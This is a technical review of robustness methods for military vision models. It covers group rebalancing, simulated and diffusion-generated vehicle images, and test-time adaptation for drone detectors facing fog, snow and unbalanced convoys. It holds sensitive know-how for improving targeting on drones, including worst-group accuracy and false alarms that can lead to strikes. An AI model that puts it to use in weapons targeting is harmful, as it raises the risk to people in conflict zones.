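The balance doesn't have to be exact. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of a simplified classifier for 117,649 different mixes of four groups. With equal groups, its accuracy averaged over the four was 92.1%. A tenth of all the mixes reached at least 91.8%, including some with very unequal groups. Their method also calculates which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest, and this is often not a move towards equal groups. This could matter a good deal for collecting military data. If tanks in snow are hard to photograph, extra pictures of lorries on sand, which are easy to take, would also weaken the link between sand and tanks.

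### Where the methods help and where they don't

Most of these results come from a few datasets that researchers built to contain a shortcut. Yang and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset and repeated the best one three times, training over 10,000 models in all. Their main results are for the hardest case, where nobody has labelled the groups and methods that need group labels have to use class labels instead.

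Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% with ordinary training and 66.2% after retraining the last layer on balanced data. The average gain was modest, but gains differed greatly between kinds of shift. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues balanced the data for either the last layer or the earlier layers and compared worst-group accuracy with ordinary training.

| Problem in the training data | Military example | Gain from balancing the last layer | Gain from balancing the earlier layers |
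|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute correlated with class | Tanks mostly on sand | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Scarce class | Few rocket launchers | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Scarce attribute | Few night images | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Missing attribute | No snow images | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The methods work when the network has learned the right features but weights them badly, so they do little when it has seen too few night images to learn what vehicles look like at night. For the same reason, Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that ordinary training produces good enough features holds for shortcuts and scarce classes but not for every kind of shift.

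Developers can gain as much from choosing the right version of a model as from a better training method. Training produces many versions to choose from, with different settings and stopping points. Methods that train without group labels often still use them to make this choice, as *ProME* (2026) does. Yang and colleagues tested choosing without group labels on six datasets. Picking the version with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below the best achieved by any version, while picking the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class lost only 1.8 points. On one set of chest X-rays, the losses were 30.9 and 0.4 points.

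Every developer already has the class labels this requires, so there is little excuse for not doing it. It can still miss a small group inside a large class, such as tanks in snow, just as overall accuracy can.

Higher worst-group accuracy also tends to come with more false alarms. Across Yang and colleagues' models, it tended to go with lower precision on the class where precision was worst. A model that finds more of the rare rocket launchers will probably also mistake more lorries for them. A commander needs to know both the worst-group accuracy and the worst-class precision before accepting such a model, particularly if its alarms can lead to a strike.

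### Groups with no training images

Reweighting can't help a group with no images, because there is nothing to give more weight to. Santurkar and colleagues tested models on kinds of animals and objects absent from training. To make the models less dependent on fine detail, they added random noise to the training images, erased patches of them, repainted their textures, or altered them slightly in whatever way caused the most errors (adversarial training). Erasing patches and adversarial training helped a little, but no technique raised the share of their accuracy that models kept on new groups by more than a few percentage points, and some lowered accuracy on the familiar groups.

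Later methods have made little difference. On one of the same tasks, which involves 17 kinds of living things, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 27.7% with ordinary training and 33.1% with the best method in their main comparison.

More hopefully, Santurkar and colleagues found that models that were more accurate on familiar groups also kept a larger share of that accuracy on new ones, so general improvements carry over to some extent. Adversarial training also made later retraining more effective. When the researchers retrained the last layer of adversarially trained models with labelled images of the new animals, accuracy came close to its original level. A force that expects to retrain its models in the field might therefore choose adversarial training beforehand, even though it helps little before the retraining.

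### Simulated and generated images

When no photographs of a group exist, developers can render a three-dimensional model of a vehicle in different landscapes, or have a generative model produce pictures from a written description. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured how well both methods work. They trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle, including the Leopard and T-90 tanks, and tested it on 449 real photographs.

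They made 150 simulated and 150 generated images of each vehicle. For the generated images, they first fine-tuned an image generator on the same 8 or 24 real photographs per vehicle that they gave the detector. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall over all vehicle types. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

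| Training images | 8 real photographs per vehicle | 24 real photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

A detector trained only on 2,250 simulated images scored 26.6. This was much lower than the score with 120 real photographs (8 of each vehicle) and more than 56 points below the score with 360 (24 of each). Adding the simulated images to the real photographs raised the score by almost 15 points when there were 8 photographs of each vehicle, and by about 5 points when there were 24.

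The generator often showed vehicles from the front even when the description specified another angle. Supplying outlines from three-dimensional models of the vehicles fixed this and raised the best score with 8 photographs from 79.1 to 82.7. However, this method requires a three-dimensional model of each vehicle, which may be hard to get for new enemy equipment.

The real training and test photographs all came from the web and mostly showed vehicles close up, so some of the advantage of real images may come from this similarity. Recognizing a distant vehicle from a drone overhead is harder. The experiment also tested scarce vehicle types, not missing seasons. It shows that simulated images can supplement a small set of real ones, but gives less reason to expect them to be an adequate substitute when there are no real images.

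*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider research for TNO and the Swedish defence research agency FOI. In several studies, more variety in lighting, background and pose improved performance on real images more than greater realism did. Adding a few real photographs also helps a lot, and the review suggests this is because they correct shortcuts based on flaws in the synthetic images. For example, if a developer adds simulated tanks in snow but no simulated lorries, every artificial-looking image contains a tank, and the model can learn to treat signs of rendering as signs of a tank. The developer can avoid this by simulating both classes in every setting.

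Generated images contain no information about a vehicle beyond what the generator has learned. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained on real images retrieved from the generator's training data consistently did better than models trained on generated images. If an archive already contains suitable photographs, finding them is a better use of time than generating substitutes.

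Simulation may be more valuable for testing than for training. A developer can render the same tank on the same road with and without snow and attribute any change in the model's answer to the snow. As Hofmeijer and colleagues note, such a test is only as reliable as the simulation, and developers cannot simulate conditions they have not thought of.

### What large general-purpose models add

Developers can start from a model already trained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures, which probably include snow and perhaps tanks in snow. Yang and colleagues found consistent and significant gains in worst-group accuracy when they started from models trained on larger and more diverse image collections. Some newer methods use models that link pictures to text. A developer describes a condition in words, such as night or snow, and the software shifts the training images' embeddings towards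 that description. This gives the detector some preparation for a group even when there are no photographs of it.

Broad training helps less where military users need it most. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that large models still lose substantial accuracy in specialised fields with little data. Models that link pictures to text have learned mainly from ordinary colour photographs, so they may be poorly suited to thermal cameras. Fokkinga and colleagues built their detector on a network trained on a very large image collection, but it still scored only 62.9 with 8 photographs of each vehicle. Broad training teaches a model what vehicles look like in general, but to distinguish two armoured personnel carriers, such as the BTR-80 and the Patria, it needs pictures of both.

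Drones can't carry the largest models. According to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study by the AI policy research institute GovAI, more capable models need more memory and heavier chips that use more power, and they are too slow for many fast drone tasks. A drone could send its images to a larger computer elsewhere, but an enemy can jam the link. If current trends hold, GovAI expects it to take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best fit on most drones. This estimate doesn't cover whether the models would be fast or reliable enough to be useful in combat.

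Another obstacle is that the leading American companies keep their models' parameters private, so drone makers can't fine-tune them on military images such as wrecked tanks. GovAI judges the best models with public parameters to be Chinese, which the US military has obvious reasons to avoid. Small, cheap drones will therefore probably keep using narrow models for some time, and the performance of these models depends heavily on which groups their developers included.

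A large model can still help before the drone takes off, when its size and speed matter less. Fokkinga and colleagues used one to describe the terrain, weather and condition of the vehicle in each of their training photographs. Such descriptions could supply the group labels that group DRO and last-layer retraining need, for much less than paying people to sort every image. Someone would have to check a sample of the descriptions, because a model that mistakes wrecks for working tanks would put those images in the wrong group.

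## How can a model adapt itself to new conditions without labels?

Unlabelled images can reveal that conditions have changed, and they can also help a model interpret new images. *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a". If the same writer's other 2s have no loops, it is probably an "a". Similarly, if every image from a drone this morning is pale and low in contrast, the cause is probably the weather or the camera, not the vehicles. Test-time adaptation tries to remove these effects as images arrive. It can help a model recognise a tank in fog, but the model can't learn from the images alone that the enemy has begun to use bread vans.

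In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate methods that change something stored in the model from those that only use more computation for each answer. Adaptation usually changes something stored, even if it is only an average, so the model can give a different answer for the same image in the afternoon than in the morning.

Researchers often compare methods on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five levels of severity. The damage leaves the objects and class proportions unchanged, so the benchmark is close to pure covariate shift and easier than conditions on a real front line.

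### Replacing the stored averages

A neural network computes many channels from an image, each responding to some feature such as an edge or a texture. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel:

x′ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is the channel's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learned. In ordinary use, μ and σ are averages stored from training. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog changes these to 5 and 2. With the stored values, a typical foggy value of 5 becomes (5 − 2)/1 = 3 before the scale and offset are applied, which is extreme for later layers. With the current batch's mean and standard deviation, it becomes (5 − 5)/2 = 0, as a typical value did in training.

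A small batch gives a noisy average, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend it with the stored one:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_batch

Here n is the number of images in the batch, and N is the number of images the stored average counts for. The variance is blended the same way. In the fog example, with N = 16 and a batch of eight, the blended mean is 3. In these early tests, adapting with batches of eight raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 39.2% to 48.6%, averaged over all severities. With N = 16, adapting to even a single image helped. Without the stored average, adaptation needed about eight images to do better than the unadapted model.

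This method needs no gradients and leaves the learned parameters unchanged. It assumes that new conditions mainly change the mean and spread of each channel, but a batch with an unusual mix of classes changes them too, even in clear weather. The benefit disappeared for networks that had trained on 3.5 billion photographs. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, have no batch normalisation layers to update.

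### Making predictions more certain

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and also adjusted γ and β, which make up less than 1% of a network's parameters. Their method, Tent, minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, the measure of uncertainty that some drift monitors use:

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. After predicting a batch, the software calculates how a small change in each γ and β would affect the average entropy, adjusts them to lower it, and uses the new values for the next batch. With only one image, the model could lower the entropy by giving all the probability to whichever class already had the most. This is harder with a batch because the same few parameters have to work for every image in it.

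Tent cut the error on ImageNet-C to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for replacing the averages alone. Tent works when a change that makes the model more certain also makes it more accurate. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measured this by comparing the entropy gradient with the gradient of the true loss. Calculating the true-loss gradient requires labels, so a unit in the field without them can't make this comparison. On average, the two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction on all three benchmarks, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 kinds of damage in each.

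The assumption is least safe when the model starts out mostly wrong. Wang and colleagues applied a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, where its error was 71.3%. Tent raised the error to 79.8%. Maven's models in the Philippines had a similarly low starting accuracy, at 30% or lower.

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) point out in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* that minimising entropy can make a wrong answer more confident without correcting it. On a benchmark of small damaged photographs in 100 classes, they report an average gap of 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for earlier adaptation methods. Tent raises confidence whether or not the answers are right, so it also undermines drift monitors that rely on falling confidence. A unit that uses Tent with such a monitor should run the monitor on a frozen copy of the source model.

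### Preparing a side task in training

Another approach gives the model a second task whose correct answers are always available. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle. The software knows the angle because it did the rotating. The network has shared early layers and then splits into two branches, one for each task. Developers train everything together:

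minimise L_main(θ_shared, θ_main) + L_side(θ_shared, θ_side)

In the field, the software adjusts only the shared layers, using only the side task:

minimise L_side(θ_shared, θ_side) over θ_shared

If fog makes the model bad at predicting rotation, training it on that task with foggy images should improve the shared layers and therefore the main branch as well. The method works on a single image. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, makes the prediction, and discards the changes to the model. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

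The side task helps only if improving at it also improves the main task. In tests on video frames with rotation prediction as the side task, test-time updates raised accuracy from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships and from 14.7% to 21.6% for dogs. Accuracy for aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%, which Sun and colleagues attribute to rotation being a less meaningful task for those images. Predicting rotation would also be a poor choice for much satellite and drone imagery, because a tank seen from directly overhead has no right way up.

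Xiao and Snoek list many alternatives to rotation, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) still uses rotation, applying it to models that process both images and text. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) instead trains a separate model of what normal features look like. After deployment, five adaptation steps adjust the network's normalisation parameters so that features from damaged images move towards the normal ones. The method raised mean accuracy on ImageNet-C for all three networks tested.

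Developers have to build a side task into the model before delivery, so a force that buys a finished model can't simply add one. A supplier can also train a model to adapt. Zhang's method draws each training batch from one group, such as one writer, lets the model adapt to the batch without labels, and trains it to be accurate after adapting. The simplest variant, based on batch normalisation, often performed best. A military version could draw each batch from a single sector or type of weather.

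### Learning from a slowly changing teacher

Tent can get steadily worse when conditions keep changing, because its mistakes alter the model, which then makes more mistakes. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tested it on photographs from 100 classes, applying 15 kinds of damage to the same photographs one after another. Its error was 37% on the first kind and 90% on the last. The unadapted model's error averaged 46% across all 15.

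Their own method, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the model. The student learns from each batch, using the teacher's predictions as pseudo-labels. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's:

new θ_teacher = α · θ_teacher + (1 − α) · θ_student

With α at its usual value of 0.999, one bad batch hardly affects the teacher. When the source model has low confidence in an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies to get a better pseudo-label. After each step, the software also picks about 1% of the student's parameters at random and resets them to their original values:

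W = M · W_source + (1 − M) · W_student

M is 1 for the parameters picked and 0 for the rest. A parameter has less than a 1% chance of going 500 steps without a reset, so the student cannot drift far from what it learned in training. CoTTA had an average error of 32.5% on the 15 kinds of damage. It adjusts every parameter, stores the student, the teacher and the original model, and by one later count needs 35 forward passes (runs of an image through the network), so it suits a server better than a drone.

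According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026), the moving average only delays the problem. The source model's share of the teacher is α raised to the number of steps. With α at 0.999, that share falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000, by which time nearly all of the teacher comes from the student's self-training. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy when Sójka and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-C sequence 20 times at the highest severity. EATA is a version of Tent that learns only from reliable images and protects important parameters, and RDumb regularly resets the whole model to its original state.

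| Method | Batches of 10 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Current batch's averages | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| EATA | 36.4% | 43.3% |
| RDumb | 34.3% | 41.7% |
| CoTTA | 3.8% | 52.8% |
| CoTTA with a frozen teacher | 27.6% | 35.4% |

CoTTA was the best method in the table with batches of 64 and the worst with batches of 10. Freezing the teacher prevented the collapse with small batches but did 17 points worse with batches of 64. Even with the larger batches, CoTTA got more and more images wrong that the source model had got right, so its lead might not have lasted on a longer stream. Other methods try to keep errors out of the teacher. One, covered in the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), filters out unreliable images before they can influence it.

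Regular resets look like the safer choice for a force that can't predict how long a deployment will last. RDumb, which uses such resets, had the highest average accuracy of all the methods across the study's five benchmarks with batches of 64. A reset also restores the exact model that testers examined.

### Shifting features and leaving the parameters alone

Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, adapt a model with one subtraction. Their method keeps a running average m of the embeddings of all the images so far. It then classifies

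h(x) − m

instead of the embedding h(x) itself. This works if new conditions move all embeddings by roughly the same amount in the same direction, and if the training embeddings were centred near zero, which theory predicts for networks trained long enough on balanced classes. Murphy and colleagues checked the first assumption on noisy photographs. The cosine similarity between an image's clean and noisy embeddings (1 means they point the same way, −1 the opposite way) averaged −0.44 before the subtraction and 0.49 after it.

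NEO raised the accuracy of ViT-Base, a vision transformer, from 55.6% to 59.2% on ImageNet-C after 64 images. It needs one forward pass and stores one vector. The first version gives old and new images equal weight in its average, so a second version uses a moving average for conditions that keep changing. The unadapted ViT-Base was already more accurate than any adapted ResNet-50 in the table above, so the choice of source model can matter more than the adaptation method.

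A related method, T3A, adapts class prototypes, the typical embeddings that a classifier compares with each new image. It builds them from the stream of incoming images, using the model's own predictions to sort the images into classes. These predictions must be reasonably accurate, and every class needs enough examples. T3A has to divide the images among 1,000 classes on ImageNet-C, while NEO estimates one average from all the images. In a recent comparison on that dataset, T3A hardly changed the accuracy.

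Before deployment, Sabour and colleagues add small correction modules to a frozen network and train them to make the features of damaged images resemble those of cleaner ones. In the field, the software adjusts only one number per module, the strength of its correction. A version that needs no clean images reached 74.9% accuracy on the 100-class benchmark, 13.3 points above the unadapted model, and roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy. It still needs damaged images for training, so it will probably help less in conditions its developers didn't anticipate.

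### Fitting adaptation onto small devices

To calculate a gradient, a computer has to keep the intermediate results of every layer, whereas in ordinary use it can discard them as it goes. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, measured how much memory this takes for ViT-Base, with the model's numbers stored at 6 bits and images processed in batches of 64. QuAR is their own method, and SPA is a recent method that uses gradients.

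| Method | Peak memory | Time per image | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.6 GB | 6.0 ms | 47.7% |
| Tent | 9.2 GB | 11.3 ms | 50.1% |
| EATA | 9.2 GB | 11.4 ms | 52.8% |
| SPA | 23.5 GB | 31.2 ms | 59.1% |
| QuAR | 1.6 GB | 6.6 ms | 54.4% |

These figures come from a desktop graphics card. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory, the gradient methods ran out of memory. Smaller batches would use less memory, but Tent did even worse with small batches in Sójka and colleagues' tests. A drone that must respond to each frame may have only one image per batch.

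Small devices usually run quantised models, which round each number to one of a few levels, such as 64 at 6 bits or eight at 3 bits. Engineers set the spacing of the levels once, using normal images. Tent needs gradients, which the software for running such models generally can't calculate, so Cha and colleagues had to add an approximation to test it. Quantisation also makes drift more harmful. If fog halves the spread of a channel, its values fall on half as many levels, and two vehicles that used to produce different numbers may now produce the same one. The loss in bits is log₂(σ_train/σ_field), where σ is the channel's spread, so halving the spread loses one bit. On damaged images, a fifth of the channels lost at least half a bit.

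QuAR corrects each channel just before the rounding:

x̂ = (1 − λ) · x + λ · [(x − μ_field) · σ_train/σ_field + μ_train]

The part in square brackets restores the training mean and spread, and λ sets how much of that correction to apply. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and now has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The full correction turns a value of 3.5 into 3, and the default λ of 0.5 turns it into 3.25. Half strength worked better than full, partly because the field averages are only estimates. The software computes them from the stream during the forward pass that produces the prediction, so it needs no second pass and changes no parameters.

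The correction goes into the last four of the network's 12 blocks, and at full strength into the final features. Applying it to the first four blocks lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 32.1%, because the later layers compounded its errors. Placed correctly, it raised accuracy from 28.4% to 36.0% at 3 bits and from 54.4% to 60.4% at 8 bits. NEO, which also needs only one pass, reached 31.9% and 58.1%. The unquantised network scored 55.6% without adaptation. Batches of one worked almost as well as batches of 64, and accuracy stayed level over ten rounds of the 15 kinds of damage.

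QuAR suits a drone better than any other method in the table, but the supplier has to ship the training means and spreads with the model. The gain on a quantised ResNet-50 was only 1.3 points, and Cha and colleagues have not yet run QuAR on software that uses only whole-number arithmetic, as many of the smallest devices do.

*FORGE* (Rehan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) targets such a device, a microcontroller with a tiny fraction of a Jetson's memory. To save computing, engineers merge each batch normalisation layer into the layer before it, which permanently fixes the stored averages. On small photographs in ten classes, updating the averages improved accuracy by 20.1 points before the merge but didn't improve it afterwards. FORGE keeps each channel's normal mean and spread from the old layer and shifts the merged layer's output back towards them. This raised accuracy by 20.9 points from 50.4%.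 Tent gained 24.9 points, but on a model the device couldn't have run. Correcting only three of the 21 layers gave 93% of the benefit. The correction used 6.8% more energy and took 22 milliseconds.

FORGE also shows how to handle single images. The number of images its running average covers is roughly the batch size divided by the update rate, or about 640 with batches of 64 and a rate of 0.1. With single images, the same rate covers only ten, too few for a stable average, so the rate has to fall to about 0.0016 to cover about as many images as before. The average is then stable, but it needs several hundred frames to adjust when a drone flies from sunshine into cloud.

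### Why detection and tracking are harder

All of these figures come from classification, in which each image has one main object and one answer. A detector must find an unknown number of objects and draw a box around each. It may score 1,000 candidate regions in a frame that contains three vehicles, so nearly all of the average entropy comes from background. If it gives a snow-covered tank a 40% chance of being a vehicle and a 60% chance of being background, minimising entropy pushes the prediction further towards background. Pseudo-labels have the same bias, because the detector draws no box around a vehicle it misses, and the software may then treat that vehicle as an example of empty ground.

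Confidence in a class is also a poor measure of whether the box is in the right place, so minimising entropy does not train the model to correct the box's position. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is five pixels too far to the left, its overlap with the true box is still 90% of their combined area. For a distant vehicle of 10 by 10 pixels, the same error reduces the overlap to 33%, which counts as a miss under the common rule that requires at least 50%.

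Detectors also need large images, so fewer fit in memory as a batch, and consecutive video frames mostly show the same objects. The closest evidence among these studies comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested CoTTA on street scenes in real fog, night, rain and snow. The model had to label every pixel, and it received one image at a time while going through the four conditions ten times. The score, which measures overlap between predicted and true regions, was 56.7% without adaptation and 58.6% with CoTTA. Replacing the averages instead gave 52.0%. In snow, Tent's score fell from 57.3% in the first round to 47.8% in the last. CoTTA's gain of 1.9 points is small compared with its gains in classification, though the network and the type of image damage also differed.

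Methods that shift features avoid some of these problems because they need neither boxes nor pseudo-labels. But most of a detector's features describe the background, so their averages change when a drone flies from open fields to a forest, even if the camera and the weather stay the same. A correction meant for fog would then alter the vehicles' features needlessly.

A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, often by comparing a vehicle's current embedding with a stored one. If adaptation changes the embeddings while the tracker is following a lorry, the lorry may stop matching its stored embedding and get a new identity. One precaution is to compare embeddings from a frozen copy of the model, but this requires running a second network on every frame. Some trackers also keep learning the target's appearance while following it. If the box slips onto a wall for a few frames, such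 a tracker learns the wall's appearance and may stay there after the lorry has driven away.

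## Why does self-adaptation fail on unbalanced data, and what repairs it?

Replacing stored averages with those of the current batch can reduce the network's accuracy when the batch has an unusual mix of classes, such as images of a column of tanks.

### A worked failure with one feature

Suppose a network distinguishes tanks from trucks by a single number. Tanks average −1 and trucks +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network classifies anything below 0 as a tank. It misclassifies a tank only when the number is more than two standard deviations above the tanks' average, which happens about 2% of the time.

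The training set had equal numbers of tanks and trucks, so its average was 0. Suppose a drone then films a column in which 90% of the vehicles are tanks. The batch average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. Re-centring subtracts this average from every value, which moves the tanks from −1 to −0.2 and the trucks from 1 to 1.8. The dividing line is still at 0, now only 0.4 standard deviations from the tanks' average, so the network misclassifies 34% of the tanks as trucks. Overall accuracy falls from 98% to 69%, even though the vehicles, the light and the camera are unchanged. Batch normalisation also divides by the batch's standard deviation, but this doesn't help because it never moves a value across 0.

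Re-centring can still be worthwhile on the same column in bad weather. If fog adds 1 to every value, the unadapted network gets half the tanks wrong, and overall accuracy is 55%. Re-centring completely removes the fog's effect but adds the error from the unbalanced batch, and accuracy rises to 69%. The software can't distinguish an unbalanced batch from a shifted sensor by the average alone. A balanced batch from a sensor that reads 0.8 too low also averages −0.8, and re-centring is the right correction for it.

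*Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) proves a similar result for four classes. When the classes are balanced, re-centring cancels a shift in the inputs. When one class becomes more common, the model mistakes it for other classes more often than it mistakes them for it, and most often for the class it most resembles. Accuracy therefore falls most on the common class, the opposite of what happens in ordinary training.

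They also tested a network on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small damaged photographs in ten classes. With equal classes, replacing the averages raised accuracy from 71.7% to 85.2%. They then thinned out the classes in steps until the most common had 100 times as many images as the rarest and made up about 40% of the total. The adapted model's accuracy fell to 67.0%, below the unadapted model's 71.4%.

### How predictions collapse

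Methods that also train the model on its own predictions can fail in a second way. Tent makes predictions more certain by strengthening whichever answer the model already favors. If the model labels most images as trucks, those images supply most of the training signal, and the update pushes similar images it is unsure about toward "truck" as well. The model then predicts "truck" even more often in the next batch. Eventually it may give only one answer, or a handful, whatever the image shows, which researchers call collapse.

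This can happen even with balanced data, because new conditions alone can skew the predictions. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) recorded how often models predicted particular classes before and after certainty training. Two of their three tests used tissue samples from hospitals other than the one that supplied the training data, and the third used foggy photographs from ImageNet-C.

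| Test | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The model probably confuses fog with the steam around a geyser. Snow could similarly cause a detector to report tanks everywhere, and certainty training would then make that error worse. But training reduced the milder skew at hospital 4, so the size of the initial error seems to matter. Nielen and colleagues call skewed predictions the root cause of collapse. In their wider tests, a repair aimed only at the skew also prevented collapse. That is better evidence for their claim than the three examples, which wouldn't establish it alone.

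A unit can watch for this without labels. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, track the effective number of predicted classes:

C_eff = exp(−Σ p̄_c · log p̄_c)

Here p̄_c is the average probability that the model has recently given to class c. With two classes, the number is 2 for an even split, 1.38 for 90/10 and 1.06 for 99/1. In their tests, errors tended to rise as this number fell. It also falls when the class proportions really change, such as when a column of tanks arrives, so a low value is a reason to look at some images but doesn't prove that the model has failed.

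### Building an unbalanced stream

Most photo benchmarks have classes of equal size and no particular order, so researchers have to create the imbalance. They most often draw random class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter controls how uneven the proportions are. With two classes and a concentration of 1, every split is equally likely, so a fifth of batches are expected to be at least 90% one class. At a concentration of 0.1, that share rises to about four-fifths.

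Other researchers sort the stream by class, so the model sees every image of one class before the next begins. In both kinds of stream, the classes can have equal numbers of images over the whole test. A third design makes the imbalance last. In one of Amar and Lindenbaum's streams, each type of damage has 50 common classes of 100 images each and 950 rare classes of one image each, so the common classes make up 84% of the images with that damage.

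*GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) lists four standard settings in order of difficulty. The settings differ in whether conditions in the data stream keep changing and whether each batch has skewed classes. The military examples here are illustrations.

| Setting | Conditions | Classes in each batch | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully test-time | One new condition | Well mixed | Steady fog, ordinary traffic |
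| Continual | Keep changing | Well mixed | Changing weather, ordinary traffic |
| Non-i.i.d. | One new condition | Skewed | Steady fog, passing convoys |
| Practical | Keep changing | Skewed | Changing weather, passing convoys |

The methods in the previous section got most of their good results in the first two settings.

### Choosing what the model learns from

A class-balanced memory stores a small number of recent images and is designed to hold equal numbers of each class, using the model's own predictions as labels. The software computes its averages or updates from the memory instead of the latest batch. If a hundred tanks pass, their images replace those of other tanks, and the few truck images stay.

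Alhuwaider and colleagues compared several kinds of memory in the practical setting on CIFAR-10-C, each with room for 32 images. The unadapted model was 56.5% accurate. Replacing its averages with those of each skewed batch cut accuracy to 24.8%. Using averages from a class-balanced memory instead gave 72.5%, and a memory that also rejected near-duplicates reached 76.1%. But a queue of the latest 32 images, without balancing classes, reached 72.6%, so class balance can't be the whole explanation. A random sample of everything seen so far reached only 50.5%, perhaps because it kept images from earlier kinds of damage.

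Adding a memory raised Tent's accuracy only from 14.8% to at most 15.7%. A better choice of images fixes bad averages, but it doesn't stop a model from training on its own mistakes. Those mistakes also affect what the memory stores. If the model labels half the tanks as trucks, its "truck" slots fill up with tanks.

Another approach is to filter the images the model learns from. EATA, the filtered version of Tent, skips images that resemble those it has already learned from and images whose predictions are uncertain, though a confidently wrong prediction can still pass the filter. Amar and Lindenbaum tested EATA on ImageNet-C with the common classes changing over time, switching off its separate protection for important parameters to test filtering alone. It was stable at a low learning rate, with an average error of 50.8%, but collapsed in four of eight runs at a much higher rate.

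### Correcting the predictions

Jang and Chung's method, DART, leaves the skewed averages in place and corrects the model's predictions instead. When the class mix changed, the re-centred model confused the same pairs of classes, such as cars with trucks and aeroplanes with ships, whether the images had noise, blur or snow. Developers can therefore train the correction before deployment, without knowing which of these conditions the model will face.

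They make batches with many different class mixes from the labelled training images, drawing the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, and run them through the re-centred model. A small second network receives two summaries of each batch, the average prediction and the average confidence. It then produces a matrix W and a vector b, which correct the model's raw scores z:

corrected scores = z · W + b

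Training adjusts the small network until the corrected scores match the labels. A penalty keeps it from changing the scores when the batch is balanced. The network needs both summaries because extreme imbalance makes all the model's predictions uncertain, and their average then looks like the average for a balanced batch.

On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy with DART stayed between 84.7% and 85.2% at every level of imbalance, whereas without it accuracy fell to 67.0%. Results were much worse with 1,000 classes. In one ImageNet-C test, where a single class made up about 83% of each stretch of the stream, replacing the averages reduced accuracy from 18.0% to 8.4%. A version of DART for large numbers of classes raised it only to 11.5%, which was still worse than not adapting the model. Most military classifiers have far fewer than 1,000 classes, which favours DART, but the supplier has to run the extra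 training while it still has the labelled images.

The method of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, makes a different kind of correction, based on order of arrival. It multiplies the model's score for each class by how often that class has followed the previous one. Suppose a tank follows a tank 90% of the time, the last vehicle was certainly a tank, and the model gives the next one a 40% chance of being a tank. The method scores tank at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and anything else at 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the chance of a tank becomes 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%.

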